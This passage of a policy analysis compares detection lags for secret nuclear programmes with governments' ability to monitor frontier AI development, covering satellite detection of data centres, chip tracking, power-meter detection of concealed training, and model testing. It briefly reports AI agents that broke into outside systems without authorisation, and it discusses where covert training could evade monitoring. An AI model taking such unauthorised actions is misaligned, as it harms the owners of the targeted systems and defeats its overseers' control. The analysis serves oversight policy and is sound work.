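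Another bias makes governments look worse, because historians and congressional committees investigate failures while routine competence, as Bollfrass points out, gets little attention. The cases in the table were chosen because they surprised somebody or started an argument, so their average lag is not the lag to expect for the next programme. Some official reviewers have also been pessimistic. According to the Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon study finds agencies ill-equipped to detect emerging nuclear nations*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the abilities needed to find undeclared facilities are "either inadequate, or more often, do not exist". The board studied the question for three years, but it was arguing for new methods and had reason to stress the gaps.

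Secrecy also hides when governments first knew. Burr reports that in 2008, 59 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA still refused to release much of its material on the intelligence work surrounding the test. An agency that spotted a plant early may keep quiet to protect its source, and the public then dates the discovery to the first public disclosure.

"Detection" can mean anything from a suspicion to proof, so the table marks the lag for the Soviet biological programme as disputed. Detection is useful in practice only if it comes while a government can still act on it. Early detection gives a government more ways to respond, as the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* argues about Israel's bomb programme, which American intelligence was late to recognize. Israel identified the Al Kibar reactor before it started up, when bombing it would not scatter radioactive material.

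The choice of starting date can change which country appears to have kept its secret longer. Counted from the start of construction, Syria's lag was six years and Iraq's was about five, since builders began work on Tarmiya in 1986. Iraq's lag seems three years longer than Syria's only if it is counted from the first research, which Davis and Kay date to 1982, while Syria's is still counted from construction.

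## What carries over to monitoring frontier AI

Companies train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, in data centres that can use nearly as much electricity as Iraq's main uranium plant at Tarmiya, whose substation could supply 175 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at about 130 megawatts.

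Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but analysts could see Tarmiya too and still did not know what it was for. Even an analyst who correctly identifies a data centre learns only how much computing its owner can do, not how capable the resulting models are. For example, photographs and electricity bills would probably not have shown that the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Better algorithms also emit nothing like the krypton and xenon from nuclear activity that samplers can detect.

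### Finding the buildings

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to go undetected by outsiders. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | Mostly possible |
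| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | No distinctive sign |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single test of software that searches satellite images. The software found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. About 3 per cent of smaller American commercial buildings also have a cooling tower, so in a country with a million such buildings, a search for towers alone would produce about 30,000 false alarms. Analysts would need a second sign, such as unusually high and steady electricity use.

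Satellite monitoring will also become less effective as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart report that computing per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If that continues, the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 megawatts, will need only about 10 megawatts in five and a half years (130 ÷ 1.6^5.5 ≈ 10). Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a country could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that repairs would be extremely difficult. Mines would be easier places to hide a data centre, and the easiest would be an ordinary industrial building, where equipment and staff could come and go without attracting attention. Centrifuge plants are hard to find for much the same reason.

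### Following the chips

Procurement records were a poor guide to hidden nuclear programmes, but chips should be easier to follow than iron and copper. One company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building.

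Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but only 15 per cent of the total to particular buildings. They expect researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Smugglers can get large numbers of AI chips past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 per cent confidence, that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, used trade records to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Even at an unrealistically low price of $10,000 per H100-equivalent,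 those shipments would be less than half a per cent of Epoch AI's low estimate.

### Estimates for covert projects

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be hard to conceal. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and the legal and political obstacles to inspection, so ruling one out could be even harder than they suggest.

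Others are more optimistic. According to Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China that Rodriguez and Cox summarize, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare. But the remaining one per cent of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, enough for two clusters of 100,000.

The AI Futures Project, which developed Plan A, estimates a less than 10 per cent chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win, assuming the agreement is in force. The chance of staying hidden alone could be much higher. For example, a project with a 50 per cent chance of staying hidden would fit this estimate if it had less than a 20 per cent chance of advancing fast enough. One reader objected that China might gain from a covert project even if it never won, because the agreement would slow the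 United States down.

Detection is much easier inside a data centre that its owner has declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter that can detect training when the operator claims to be running only finished models. Chips that train a model together usually repeat the same cycle in step, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Over a long run, the method caught most concealed training within a day. However, it depends on that rhythm, and inspectors need permission to install the meter.

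### People and direct tests

A power meter can show that training is under way but not what the model will be able to do. Governments watching the Soviet biological programme had a similar problem, and they learned the answer from people who had worked in it. Scher and Thiergart list spies, whistleblowers, leaks and interviews among the ways to look for secret AI projects, and think governments could have such methods ready within a year.

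Insiders do not always speak up. Other researchers knew about the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies, announced in 2018, but did not stop him, according to Vermeer (2024) in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the American research organization RAND. A small AI team would also have fewer potential informants than Biopreparat had.

Inspectors who work inside a company can read records that outsiders can't. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI learned far more about the agents than Hugging Face could have learned alone. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, much as Iraq once limited the IAEA to declared areas. Stationing inspectors at a company permanently would help only if they could choose what to examine.

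Testing the model itself is the most direct method. It has no close counterpart in the nuclear cases, because outside governments could not obtain a Soviet bomb and measure its yield. A tester with access to an AI model can give it thousands of tasks, but the results apply only to the version the developer provides.

### What governments had at the end of 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta before release. For these tests, it removes many of the restrictions that the public versions have, and it has no power to approve or ban a model, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*.

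Britain's AISI depends on voluntary agreements for access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic gave no organization outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold newer models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. In October the British AI minister said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last.

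The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), took its new name in 2026 because the administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". By November it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Together the two institutes cost about $90 million, compared with the CTBTO's $139 million for watching for nuclear tests.

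The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it a month later. The underlying order asks companies to share previews of powerful models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for China to set up systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the measures China has adopted. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and official guidelines of September 2025 recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Since 2023, providers of public AI services have had to pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues think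 these measures deal mainly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophic risks. Rules for public services also seem not to cover a model that a company uses only internally, like the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

Private groups do much of the publicly visible satellite monitoring, but what intelligence agencies can see is secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as an independent check on lists of data centres, which vary in accuracy.

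### Calibration, confirmation and ambiguous results

Seismologists could check their formulas against about 2,000 earlier nuclear tests, but AI testers have no comparable set of models whose dangerous abilities they know from other evidence. They can compare models with people. AISI, for example, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete on its own, by how long the task would take human experts. Testers can also keep their questions secret, so that a model cannot have learned the answers. The company Scale AI did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with CAISSI. The best of about 30 models got roughly 67 per cent right, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, so the test can still measure improvement.

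A test stops being useful for measurement once models pass all of it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was AISI's hardest hacking test. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had solved the test the first time it was used, one of them in just over five hours. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The test did not show how the models would do against human defenders, because the network had none.

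*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a programme for testing AI systems. In this model, evaluators should divide their effort between tests for the most severe dangers and tests just beyond what current systems can do, which limits the delay before they notice that a system has crossed a threshold. However, the model assumes that all dangers lie on one scale, whereas a system might be excellent at hacking and mediocre at chemistry. Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* simulates the same delay from trends in AI ability and the cost of testing.

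The delay matters more when capability grows quickly. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon of the best models on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier its estimate had been 8 months. METR's figure for software tasks was 4.2, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If a government notices something after a lag of *L* months, and the doubling time is *D* months, then

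growth during the lag = 2^(L ÷ D)

The Australian government's lag in the Medicare case was 88 days, or 2.9 months. If the length of task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it would grow by about 50 per cent in that time, or by about 30 or 60 per cent with the other two doubling times. North Korea's enrichment hall stayed hidden for 19 months, which would be about four doublings, or a 16-fold increase (5-fold to 23-fold with the other estimates). Even the high figures could be too low, because two models released after February did much better than AISI's trend. AISI also warns against treating any single benchmark as a precise measure, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

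The AISI and METR estimates support each other, but both measure task length, so a flaw in that method would affect both. Different kinds of evidence would provide better confirmation. A jump in test scores, power records that show a large training run and an engineer's account of a new technique are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. As with the double flash, the people who judge the evidence would need to see all of it.

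The closest thing to an agreed procedure for ambiguous results is a list of ten voluntary practices that three American agencies published on 16 October 2026. It defines a "control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. It also defines a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). The agencies ask companies to report both to the government and to use independent evaluators (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

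A shared definition of a near-miss is valuable because OpenAI staff saw unauthorized activity weeks before the Hugging Face attack and treated it as a software problem. But the practices leave the company's leaders to decide whether the risk is low enough to resume work. They also address misbehaviour rather than capability. A government would still need to decide who reviews a surprising test result, how soon, and how likely a dangerous capability must be before officials order more tests, tighter security or a delay. It would be better to decide this beforehand, when nobody knows whose model the result will affect.

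### Objections to the comparison

Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds none of them a perfect precedent. Nuclear controls have concentrated on bomb material, tests and missiles, which governments can track. The end products of AI development are digital, such as code and the numbers that make up a trained model, so Vermeer thinks the nuclear approach will be of limited use unless AI has comparable physical assets. Chips are the obvious candidate, but a thief who copies a finished model does not need the chips used to train it. American export restrictions on encryption probably slowed its spread, but determined users still obtained it.

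Vermeer writes about controlling technology, which is harder than detecting it. A government that cannot stop people from copying a model may still be able to find out what the model can do.

A stronger objection is that most frontier developers are private American companies. The US government could not question Soviet engineers, but it can demand records from OpenAI. The EU, California and New York have also adopted rules on reporting serious AI incidents. This is a good reason to rely on law and inspectors before satellites. But law and inspectors are much less useful to a country like Britain, which has no major developer of its own, or to the US government when it wants to know about a Chinese laboratory.

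AI development also has no single event like a nuclear explosion. A model gains abilities throughout its training, and users may discover more after its release. No instrument will confirm a new ability the way a seismometer confirms a nuclear test, and event lag is meaningful only for releases and incidents. But the Soviet biological programme produced no explosion to detect either, and outsiders could still look for informants and ask how long it had been running.

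"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI is like electricity and that its economic effects will take decades. New methods can appear suddenly, but people then have to build applications, and organizations have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign them. The essay also argues against reading too much into test scores. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which shows little about whether it could practise law.

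If this is right, governments will have years to notice AI's economic effects. The argument is weaker for security, because a state can hack its rivals with a few skilled operators and without reorganizing its economy. The essay locates the risks mainly in deployment, but the OpenAI agents broke into outside systems while the company was still training and testing models. Giving an agent internet access could count as deployment under the essay's argument, but governments were not watching for that kind of deployment. The essay also calls on policymakers to prioritize reducing uncertainty, which is a reason to fund monitoring even if progress is gradual.

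Finally, AI companies advertise their achievements, whereas Stalin hid his atomic bomb, so published papers and public products are much better sources on AI than they were on Soviet physics. But companies decide when to publish. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 seven months before announcing it. Companies also want to impress investors, so some of their claims may be no more reliable than Soviet boasts about missiles after Sputnik. Testers can check a claim about a released model within days, but to test an unreleased model they need the company's permission or a law that gives them access.
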